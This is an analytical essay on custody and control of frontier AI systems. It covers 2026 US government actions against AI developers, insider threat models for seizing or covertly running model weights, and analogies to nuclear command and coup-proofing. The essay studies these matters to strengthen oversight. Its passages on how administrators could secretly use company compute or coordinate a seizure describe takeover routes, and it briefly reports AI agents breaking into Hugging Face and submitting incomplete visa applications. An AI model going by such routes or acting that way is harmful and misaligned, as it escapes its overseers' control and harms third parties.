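The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, made three departments responsible for the secure release of frontier models. It set a 60-day deadline for the treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of the government's cyber-defence agency). They had to consult the White House chief of staff and the president's science adviser, among others. According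 to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and RUSI notes that the public has not been told what the access involves. Officials might only send questions to a model on the company's servers, or they might receive a copy, which would give them much more power to operate it. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand information and test models under a published law. Leicht says the administration later refused to publish its framework for access. The order is voluntary, so officials have no legal power to block a release, but they have a month in which to ask for a delay.

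On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, three days earlier. The government cited national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

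Anthropic cut off American customers even though the directive didn't tell it to. By RUSI's account, the company did so to avoid the difficulty of complying, so the directive caused the suspension of Fable 5 but Anthropic decided how far it went. Even if Anthropic had cut off only foreign nationals, its foreign engineers and administrators would have lost access to models the company trusted them to maintain. The commerce secretary had gained the power to block the company's customers and some of its staff from accessing the models, but not the power to run the models himself.

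The government eventually let Fable 5 return. According to Leicht, Anthropic first had to explain in long negotiations how its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests. He thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government.

The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated it a supply-chain risk. RUSI points out that a company with this label has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. But Anthropic kept custody of its models throughout the dispute, and it sued, asking a court to overrule the Pentagon. After meeting company leaders at the G7 summit in June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

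The dispute also gave the Pentagon a reason not to depend on one supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June to the heads of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, calls AI one of the most transformative technologies in the history of US national security. The administration said it would bring in models from several companies, which would let officials turn to another company if one refused to allow a use.

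These events are evidence that the state can overrule a company's access decisions, at least for a time, but weaker evidence that it will take custody of its models. Officials blocked releases and threatened a company's business, but no public account describes them running a model against its developer's wishes. The companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since the government is a valuable customer.

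### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he assigned the Force to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

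Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members also include Vice-President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

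The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from that meeting, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that, according to the White House, the charter established the Force itself for 120 days, so the Force may end when its report is due.

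The Force's known work is policy, despite its military-sounding name. Michael leads a committee on how companies should warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. Kupor's committee deals with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's with law enforcement and responsibility. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Congress has passed no law giving the Force powers. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing.

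The Force's leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs, however. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton sets the government's rules for security clearances, and Kupor's office sets standards for vetting federal employees. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies. Companies may therefore follow the Force's instructions even when no law requires them to. When Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during testing, Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repetition, according to MeriTalk (2026). The Force is considering whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory.

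No public description of the Force includes guards, data centres, accounts or encryption keys. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as hostile states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. In early December, companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on their internal controls, met officials to discuss next steps. They want an independent committee to start overseeing their compliance by 31 January, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Under these plans, the companies would still do most of the guarding.

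### The guard problem inside the state

If the state did take custody, it would still need people to guard the system, and they might be more dangerous than the company staff they replaced. A company's access team can lock out the chief executive, but a security service can also detain people, watch its critics and classify evidence of its own actions. A company's board can ask the police and the courts for help against rogue staff, whereas a government whose security service turned against it would depend on another armed body staying loyal.

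In August 1991, the KGB guarded the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and ran his secure communications. Its chairman joined a plot against him, and the head of its bodyguard department went to Gorbachev's holiday villa with the delegation that confined him there. The coup collapsed within three days, but until then his telephones were dead and the service meant to protect him kept him out of contact with the rest of the state.

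The president himself might be the danger. A president who controlled the only frontier AI project and could classify its work would have less reason than a company's chief executive to fear that the state would stop him from taking sole use of the system. Harris and Harris accept that a successful project would leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee it might end up with more power than any leader in history.

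They want checks in place before the project needs them, including protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report problems and an oversight team that talks directly to the researchers. But they leave the hardest details open, such as how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a compromised leader. The security they demand also makes these checks harder to apply, since it requires a small group to keep many of the project's decisions secret.

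Leicht wants to prevent the intelligence agencies from gaining sole charge. He would keep civilian agencies involved and have outside evaluators become better at testing models than the NSA, so that officials could no longer claim that only they had the expertise. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to get around it.

### When courts and legislatures can overrule an agency

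Supporters of state custody can reply that public agencies answer to courts and elected legislatures, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board he may have helped choose. Courts ended President Truman's wartime seizure of the steel mills within two months. Congress can also tell the agencies how to organise themselves. For example, the law reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* ordered the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026 and named the senior officials who must sit on it.

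But judges and legislators can overrule only what they know about. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law on foreign surveillance because the people who sued could not show that the NSA was intercepting their messages or was about to. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the agency was also collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, which a secret court had approved since 2006. An appeals court ruled the programme illegal in 2015 and Congress ended it the same year, but both acted only after someone with access had broken the rules to expose it.

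Truman's seizure of the steel mills was public from the first day, and the owners sued at once. If the NSA quietly delayed an AI company's release, the company might have no formal decision to challenge. If the reasons were secret, it might have to argue its case without seeing them. The reply is therefore weaker against the small, classified steps that Leicht expects than against an open seizure.

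Legislators must also be willing to use their powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that includes a role for independent evaluators. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, because laws written during an emergency, such as the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, often give the executive more power. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and Engadget expects them to investigate the AI companies. Democrats will control the committees, so they could question the agencies too, but a Congress controlled by the president's own party would have less reason to do so.

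Even a clear ruling depends on the people with custody of the model to carry it out. If a court ordered an agency to restore a company's access to its own model, an officer inside the agency would have to change the permissions. If the president told that officer to ignore the court, the officer would be like the company administrator who gets conflicting orders from the board and the chief executive. Nobody outside the agency could carry out the ruling instead if the agency held the only keys.

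## Whether custody of an AI system gives control of it

An agency that held the only keys to a model could ignore a court, but it might still be unable to use the model. People disagree about how much power comes with custody. Some assume that whoever has the weights has the power. Others think that weights are useless without chips, electricity and people who know how to run them, so a security team that seized only the weights would gain little.

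Custody of the weights could give control of an AI system because they are the expensive part, and someone who has them can skip most of the work of training. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. But weights do nothing until a machine runs them, and they come without most of the company's know-how, although an expert could work out some of it by studying them.

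### What a running system needs

A company needs at least seven things to run a frontier system: the weights, serving software, chips, electricity, skilled staff to fix faults, network access so that users can reach the system, and legal permission to operate it. Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, divides the work among them and sends back answers. The recovery times in the table are rough judgements and assume that the company's leaders still control everything else.

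| Input | Who could deny it | How soon a leader could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Key administrators | Minutes if another officer has a key; months if the company must train the model again |
| Serving software | The engineers who maintain it | Hours or days, from a backup |
| Chips | The data-centre or cloud operator | Days or weeks if another operator has room; a year or more if someone must build a new site |
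| Electricity | The site operator or the power company | Minutes if someone has switched it off; months if someone has wrecked the equipment |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves | Days to months, depending on how many refuse |
| Network access | Network and identity administrators | Hours or days |
| Legal permission | A government or a court | Days to years |

The recovery time depends heavily on whether the denial is reversible. A colleague with the same permissions can undo an administrator's password change, but if the administrator destroys the last key, nobody can restore it, even if the board orders it. Physical guards have less control than their job suggests, because they can keep repair crews out of a data centre, but the machines inside may run for days without a visit.

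Someone can stop the system by denying any one of these inputs for long enough, but a group that wants to run it elsewhere needs almost all of them. The group might manage without legal permission, though few large cloud companies would then knowingly rent it chips. If it has an 80% chance of securing each of the other six inputs, independently, its chance of securing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

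But insiders may not need to collect the inputs, because their employer already has them. An identity administrator could create an account and use the company's own system, with its chips, electricity and staff. Unauthorized users did something similar when they reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such access lets insiders operate the model until somebody notices, and heavy use is hard to hide because it takes computing power away from other projects. A chief executive could explain the missing computing power as a confidential project much more easily than an administrator could.

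### The weights with a thousandth of the computing power

Someone who had an AI's weights but not its developer's chips could not run it on the same scale. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of its AI, if AI used computing as efficiently as the human brain does. The estimate is based on 10²³ calculations a second, which would take the equivalent of 100 million H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022) working at 40% of their top speed.

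Suppose a group of insiders has the same weights but a thousandth of the computing power, or 10²⁰ calculations a second. That would be enough to run 1,000 copies using the highest estimate for the brain (10¹⁷), or 10 million using the lowest (10¹³).

The group's workforce would be a thousand times smaller than the company's, wherever the true figure lies in the range, so it would probably lose any contest that depended on the amount of work done, such as a race to train a better model. Its position against people who had no such model is much less certain. Because the copies never need to rest, 1,000 of them would do the work of about 5,000 people, while 10 million would do the work of 50 million, more than twice the world's research and development workforce. Forethought thinks the upper end of its range is more plausible, partly because AI that can do research would probably find ways to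 use computing more efficiently.

Even a thousandth of the company's computing power amounts to 100,000 H100s. Each draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 70 megawatts. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but security staff still couldn't hide a site of that size. They would need help from a data-centre operator, who could then cut them off. A few people with money might more realistically rent 100 H100s, which on the same assumptions could run between one and 10,000 copies.

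The example counts copies and ignores how well each one works. With the same weights, OpenAI's o1 model solved about 20% of the problems in a mathematics competition when it had little computing power per answer, and about 80% when it had much more. A group with few chips would therefore have to choose between running fewer copies and accepting worse answers. The weights must also fit in the chips' combined memory, so a group with too few chips might hardly be able to run the model.

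The number of copies matters less for some kinds of harm. A thief who wants to find one flaw in a bank's software may need only a few. This could be a disaster for the bank, but the AI company would still control its own system.

### Always and never

States have had to separate possession from use for much longer with nuclear weapons. In his 2017 testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver describes what he calls the always/never dilemma. A country's weapons must always be ready when its lawful leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one aim can make the other harder. For example, giving more officers the power to launch makes it harder for an enemy to disable them all,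 but it also raises the chance that one will launch without permission. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, states have moved back and forth between delegating control and keeping it at the top.

An AI company has a milder version of the problem. If ten people can recover the encryption keys, the company can restart quickly when one of them refuses to help, but any of the ten might misuse the keys. Limiting recovery to one person leaves fewer people to watch but makes the company depend on that person.

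The best-known technical answer for nuclear weapons is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, recounts its origin in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Weapons*. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress discovered that the protection for American nuclear weapons in Europe amounted to one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. With the lock, a sentry who took a weapon couldn't use it without the code. Officials who knew the code still needed the cooperation of the people holding the weapon, so either side could prevent its use.

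Locks work only if people use them as intended. Feaver argues that rules matter more than equipment, and that the people who apply the rules matter most. He describes a "paradox of control", in which commanders impose such tight restrictions that their subordinates invent workarounds that the commanders may not know about or understand. Tertrais reports that until 1977 the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command apparently had launch procedures for its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes.

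Some nuclear custodians have been able to use the weapons themselves, as well as block their use. Until the early 1990s, the commanders of American missile submarines were technically able to launch without outside input, and British commanders still were when Tertrais wrote. Governments chose to give crews this power, despite the risk, because a submarine might lose contact with its leaders in a war. This suggests that what custodians can do depends largely on how the system's designers balanced ensuring that the weapons would always work when ordered against ensuring that they would never be used without authorization.

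### Algeria, April 1961

The French army came close to a dispute over a nuclear device in 1961. On the night of 21 April, four generals who opposed Algerian independence seized the capital, Algiers. Scientists and soldiers were then preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Sahara about a thousand miles to the south.

President Charles de Gaulle ordered General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test, to bring the explosion forward from 1 May, while General Maurice Challe, a leader of the revolt, ordered him to delay it. According to Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French nuclear programme, Challe telephoned Thiry and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry gave a vague answer and seems to have hesitated for about a day. Some of the soldiers at Reggan openly sympathised with the revolt, and the commander of French forces in the Sahara had joined it.

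Thiry detonated the device at dawn on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up. The explosion yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the scientists expected. Heat and blowing sand may have reduced the yield, or the team may not have finished preparing the device.

Tertrais thinks de Gaulle had the device blown up mainly to show that he was still in charge, although the usual explanation is that France wanted to keep the rebels from capturing it. If de Gaulle had feared its capture, Tertrais reasons, he would have ordered its immediate destruction. Thiry and the scientists on the site were more worried about who might take it.

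If the rebels had captured the base, they would have had the parts of a bomb but almost certainly no weapon. The staff kept the nuclear parts and the explosives in separate buildings, and the equipment to assemble them was in a test tower about 50 kilometres away. The team had designed the device to explode in that tower, not to travel. In one engineer's account, the head of the technical team sent the heavily guarded convoy to the tower empty, while a colleague drove the nuclear parts there in a small Citroën.

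People at the base feared that the rebels would use the device for blackmail. Having it might have given Challe a bargaining chip or a propaganda success, even if he could not use it. Thiry had more practical power, because he could delay the test and blame the weather, or end the dispute permanently by setting off the device. An administrator who destroyed the last key to an AI model would also end a dispute permanently, but without carrying out an order to use the model.

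### Moscow, August 1991

During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters took the briefcase that linked him to the Soviet nuclear command. The other two such briefcases belonged to the chief of the general staff and the defence minister, who was one of the plotters. According to Tertrais, the plotters had all three at some point.

The briefcases were communication devices, so they were useful only if the people at the other end responded. The plotters had the briefcases, but the commanders of the three strategic services blocked their use by cutting the plotters off from the nuclear command network. The commander of the missile forces also visibly lowered the alert level of the mobile missiles, reportedly to reassure Washington, though according to another account, he recalled them to supervise their crews.

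The commanders may have been able to do more than that. According to The Moscow Times, officers testified that the country's top political leader didn't have to approve a nuclear strike, and Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the plotters, concluded that senior generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces. The CIA similarly judged that political leaders probably could not launch without the general staff, and probably could not stop it from launching on its own. The press reported the CIA's assessment in 1996, and it appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Unsanctioned Use of Russian Nuclear Weapons*.

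Accounts of the Soviet system conflict, so nobody should rely too heavily on any one of them. But if the accounts given here are right, the most visible symbol of control did not give actual control. This was alarming even after the coup had failed. The American senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

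General Alexander Korzhakov, the head of President Boris Yeltsin's bodyguard, made the same mistake as the plotters. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, Korzhakov illegally took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." He could keep Yeltsin from using that briefcase, but he still needed the generals to launch anything.

Ukraine had a similar problem on a larger scale when the Soviet Union broke up and left thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Its government first tried to become able to stop Russia from launching them, and later ordered a study of whether Ukraine could get past the launch codes. By 1996 it had given up all the weapons in return for compensation and security assurances. Ukraine never became able to launch the missiles on its own, but having them on its soil still gave it some leverage in negotiations.

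By Tertrais's count, severe political crises affected the security or control of nuclear weapons in four of nine states that built them. The clearest case in which custodians may have acted on their own was in China. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, in a test that some regarded as unauthorised. Even if the test was unauthorised, the missile force used the weapon for a demonstration and did not take control of the state.

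### How an AI system differs from a warhead

A warhead can be in only one place, so anyone who takes it deprives its owner of it. Copying a model's weights can give a thief some power to operate the model, but no power to stop the company from using it. Copies can also protect the company from its own staff. If a second team in another building holds a spare copy and a separate set of keys, the team that holds the original can't keep the company from using the model for long.

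Soldiers holding a warhead keep it until someone persuades them to hand it over or takes it by force, but a company can cut off access to an AI system remotely by canceling accounts or refusing to send a machine the key it needs. This gives the guards at any one site less power and the administrators who can cancel the accounts more. The company loses this control over a stolen copy once someone has decrypted it and moved it to machines the company can't reach, because the copy then has no equivalent of a warhead's permissive action link.

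An AI system needs chips, electricity and repairs for as long as anyone wants to use it, whereas a bomb has to work only once. People who seized an AI system would therefore need its suppliers and engineers to keep cooperating, and each of them would have many chances to refuse. Blocking the use of an AI system also does harm sooner than blocking the use of a weapon. A company that can't run its model starts losing money within minutes, but a missile that nobody can launch for a week may do its owner no harm if there is no war.

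### Rival systems and the price of a refusal

A customer who loses access to one AI model can often buy an equivalent from a competitor the next day, whereas a country that loses access to its own nuclear weapons cannot. If a day's use of the blocked system is worth *V* to someone, a day's use of the best substitute is worth *A*, and the block lasts *T* days, the block costs that person (*V* − *A*) × *T*. For example, if a government department gets $10 million of value a day from a model and $9 million from the next best one, a ten-day block costs it $10 million. With no substitute, the block would cost $100 million.

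A rival system helps the department but hurts the company, because customers can switch to the rival during the outage and some won't return. The rival system therefore reduces the security team's power over the public but may increase its power over its employer. It also makes the company's own system less valuable to whoever ends up running it, because they will face competitors with systems nearly as good.

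How quickly a substitute arrives depends on who builds it. Forethought cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing about two and a half times a year, while the computing needed for any given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Groups with less money could therefore often match a frontier model a year or two later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate for language models between 2012 and 2023, with the computing needed halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing.

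The largest companies are even closer to one another in capability. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led the results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and progress has not slowed since. A custodian who planned to withhold one model for a year as leverage would therefore run a large risk that it would no longer be the best.

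Forethought expects the gap to widen if AI takes over AI research. A company that got far enough ahead could extend its lead by buying more chips, pressing for legal restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them. A government that merged the companies into one project might gain a lead of many years. The project's system would then have no good substitute, and the few people with custody of it would have far more bargaining power than any company's access team has now. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers, mainly to prevent coups. This would also limit what any one company's security staff could gain by refusing to work.

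### How to find out

The evidence so far suggests that custody gives people the power to block a system's use more readily than the power to operate it. The Soviet commanders could cut off the plotters, and Thiry could have delayed the French test, while the people who held briefcases or had missiles on their soil could do little with them alone. The submarine commanders are an exception, and so is an administrator who can secretly use the company's own machines. None of these nuclear cases involved something that people could copy, so the conclusion about AI also depends on how many inputs a system needs.

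The power to block access matters only if the block can outlast the dispute. If OpenAI's access team had been able to block everyone for a week in November 2023, it might have affected whether Sam Altman returned, but an hour would have changed nothing. The recovery times in the table above are therefore the most important numbers to replace with measurements.

A company could measure them with an exercise on a test copy of the system, in which it tells some of its access administrators to stop cooperating for a day or two while the rest of the staff try to get the system running. The most useful results would be how many hours that takes, how many people could have caused the same delay alone, and whether anyone outside the security department could restore access. A second exercise could measure how much computing power an insider could use before someone noticed. It would be better to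 repeat both with different people absent, since a company may depend on one experienced engineer without realising it.

Feaver warns that the side effects of a change to nuclear command may become clear only after people have thoroughly tested the system. A similar test at an AI company would probably reveal forgotten accounts and unofficial shortcuts. The company would have good reason not to publish those, but it could publish its recovery time and let an independent auditor check the rest. If several companies recovered within an hour, their security staff would have little leverage unless many of them acted together, whereas three or four administrators might have leverage if recovery took weeks.

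## Whether security staff would act together against their leaders

Most employees who could badly disrupt their employer never try. Three or four administrators who could hold up an AI company for weeks would still have to decide to do it and trust one another. People who expect guards to end up choosing rulers assume that anyone with the means to intervene eventually will. The hope that security staff will stop a dangerous leader also depends on them acting, though for better reasons.

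### One guard's choice

A guard who thinks of turning against a leader can compare the gamble with the value of staying put. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability *p* and brings a prize *V*, failure costs *L*, and staying loyal is worth *w*. The guard defects if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *w*

Let *V* be 100, *L* 50 and *w* 10. If the guard thinks the chance of success is 30%, the left side is −5, which is less than *w*, so he stays loyal. At 50% it is 25, so he defects. He defects once *p* exceeds (*w* + *L*) ÷ (*V* + *L*), which here is 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

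A leader can therefore misjudge a guard whose character he knows well. If the leader thinks a coup attempt has a 30% chance of success, he sees no need to offer the guard more. But if the guard thinks the chance is 50%, the leader would have to raise the value of staying loyal from 10 to 25, or the penalty for failure from 50 to 80, to keep him loyal. The guard is unlikely to tell the leader his estimate, because he would be admitting that he had thought about a coup.

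An AI company's administrator usually stands to gain much less than a throne, since helping one side win a dispute won't make them chief executive. With *V* at 20 and the other figures unchanged, the administrator would need to be about 86% sure of success. Conviction can change that threshold. An administrator who thinks the chief executive is about to seize power may value stopping him very highly, and one who takes a promise seriously may count breaking it as a loss even if the attempt succeeds.

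In a dispute between the chief executive and the board, staff have no clearly loyal choice, and the winner may punish anyone who helped the loser. If the rewards and penalties from each side are about equal, a self-interested administrator will support the side that looks more likely to win.

### Threats that turn out to be smaller than expected

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a dangerous enemy makes seizing power less attractive, because a general who takes over still has to deal with that enemy. The paper disputes the usual conclusion that rulers who face dangerous enemies also run the greatest risk of a coup. That conclusion is based on the idea that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow him.

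In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how well to arm him. The general's strength *S* is his competence multiplied by his resources. He defeats the ruler's own defenders, whose strength is 1, with probability *S* ÷ (*S* + 1), and he defeats an enemy of strength *T* with probability *S* ÷ (*S* + *T*). If the enemy loses, a loyal general keeps a benefit *b*, and one who has overthrown the ruler gets 1. Attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by *c*.

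McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use 0.25 for *b* and 0.30 for *c*, with enemies of strength 1 and 4. With these values, a ruler who is certain that the enemy's strength is 4 would give the general a strength of 4. The general would then beat the ruler's defenders 80% of the time.

| | Enemy of strength 4 | Enemy of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the general beats the enemy | 50% | 80% |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
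| Value of a coup | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 |
| General's choice | Stays loyal | Attempts a coup |

The same general with the same army is loyal if the enemy is strong but not if it is weak. A ruler who knew the enemy was weak would have kept the general's strength just under 2.2, and the general would have stayed loyal. In this model, the ruler can always prevent a coup when he and the general both know how serious the threat is, although he may have to leave the army too weak to fight well.

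Coups occur when the ruler overestimates a threat to the state and the general knows how serious it actually is. A ruler who underestimates the threat gives the general too few resources either to attempt a coup or to defend the state.

The evidence for this is indirect, because it is hard to measure how far rulers and generals disagree about a threat. McMahon and Slantchev cite a study by Piplani and Talmadge, which found that coups are less likely during wars, and another that found the same for international crises. In a war, rulers and generals can both see the danger. But soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to plot, which would explain the wartime finding even if disagreement about the enemy played no part. Mali's army overthrew the president during a rebellion in March 2012, so an obvious threat doesn't always keep soldiers loyal.

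At AI companies, too, the security staff who read the logs know more about attempted break-ins than the executives who set their budget. Suppose a chief executive is alarmed by espionage and lets the security department suspend anyone and read every message without a second person's approval. If the spies are less active than he fears, the department has far more power than its work requires, and its staff know this before he does. The comparison with an army is weaker than it looks, though, because a security department that removed the chief executive wouldn't gain control of the company the way a general who overthrows a government gains control of the state.

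Leaders of AI companies have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a threat. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp what one of their teams had noticed weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this kind of mistake leaves the state exposed to its enemies, but the army stays loyal.

### Whether leaders prefer loyal staff to able ones

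Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that guards' superior knowledge can make them less loyal. In their 2011 paper on dictators and their viziers (chief ministers), a competent vizier can better judge how strong the ruler's enemy is, so he knows better when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler may therefore choose someone less able, who is more likely to stay loyal and will accept lower pay. But the ruler doesn't want a complete fool, who would waste money defending him against harmless enemies.

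McMahon and Slantchev object that competence costs the ruler nothing, whereas troops and weapons are expensive. In their model, the ruler does best to hire the most competent general available and give him fewer resources. They also think it odd that Egorov and Sonin's competent vizier is no better than an incompetent one at defeating the enemy. If incompetence made defeat more likely, the ruler would be less willing to choose an incompetent vizier.

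Sonin called the theory a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for exact forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two co-authors have been working on a successor model in which the right-hand man can try to take the dictator's place.

An able administrator at an AI company knows which accounts nobody reviews and which alarms don't work. A chief executive who feared such a person could appoint someone who wouldn't notice these things, but that person would also miss an intruder. The chief executive could instead keep the able administrator and reduce the job's permissions, as McMahon and Slantchev's argument suggests. But their model has only one general, so it can't explain how several people come to act together.

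### What each expects the others to do

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied coups in Ghana, argues in his book *Seizing Power* that a military coup is mainly a contest over expectations. In Tom Davidson's summary of the argument on the AXRP podcast, soldiers don't want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so most want to be on the winning side, whichever that is. Plotters seize radio stations because a broadcast reaches every unit at once. They announce that the senior generals have taken over rather than that the whole country supports them, which nobody would believe. If no one contradicts the announcement, it becomes more convincing.

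In this account, *p* depends on what each person expects the others to do. Suppose ten officers each face the choice described earlier, with *V* at 100, *L* at 50 and *w* at 10, and that *p*, the chance of success, equals the share of them who join. Each will join only if *p* is above 40%. If they all expect two officers to join, nobody will, but if they all expect seven, everyone will. The officers have the same grievances and leader in both cases, so an outsider couldn't predict the result from their motives alone.

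A minority can win in this way. In Davidson's example, a plotter with a tenth of the army occupies the main buildings and frightens the senior commanders into silence. Two-thirds of the soldiers may prefer the old leader, but each may accept the new one if they don't know how many others agree. An incumbent can also use publicity to stop a coup. In July 2016, Turkish plotters made a newsreader announce their takeover on state television. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets, and the coup had failed by morning.

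At an AI company, the broadcast might be a message to all staff saying that the head of security has recognised a new chief executive. Administrators could verify part of the claim by checking whose accounts still worked, and they could phone one another. But if a colleague had already disabled the old chief executive's account, they might conclude that the change of leadership was settled and leave the account disabled.

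A small team that controls access to an AI system avoids some of the difficulties an army faces in plotting against its leaders. If each colleague a plotter approaches has a 10% chance of reporting the plan, the risk of exposure is 19% when recruiting two people and 88% when recruiting 20. Where three people hold all the necessary permissions, they can agree on the whole plan in one private conversation. A leader would then have little warning, and no large group of undecided staff to win over.

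### Rival forces

Rulers who fear one armed force often set up rival forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, so that none can seize power unopposed. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin has compiled the main data on whether it works. As she explained in *6+1 Questions* (2021), she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to trace security forces in 110 countries. The data cover 375 forces from 1960 to 2010.

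De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival security forces. Rival forces help mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by stopping plotters from coordinating. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, members of a rival force expect a new regime to demote them or disband their unit. The book's case studies cover 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed.

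However, counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because the army resents losing money and status to the new force. Suppose a hypothetical country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 2% chance of losing power. A new force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 7% in its first year. The ruler's risk rises to 2.1% that year, then drops to 1.2% if the chance of an attempt returns to 4%.

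The type of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge, coup attempts became more likely after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services. There was no statistically significant rise after they created presidential guards or militarised police, though Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard in Ghana did provoke the army, which overthrew him in 1966. Armed rivals also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, as happened in the Dominican Republic in 1965.

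De Bruin can't rule out that cause and effect run the other way. Rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, and some would have faced an attempt anyway. Other researchers have got different results with different measures. *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement* notes that Powell (2012) found no significant link between the number of effective ground forces and coups, but that paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and successes. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold with other indicators.

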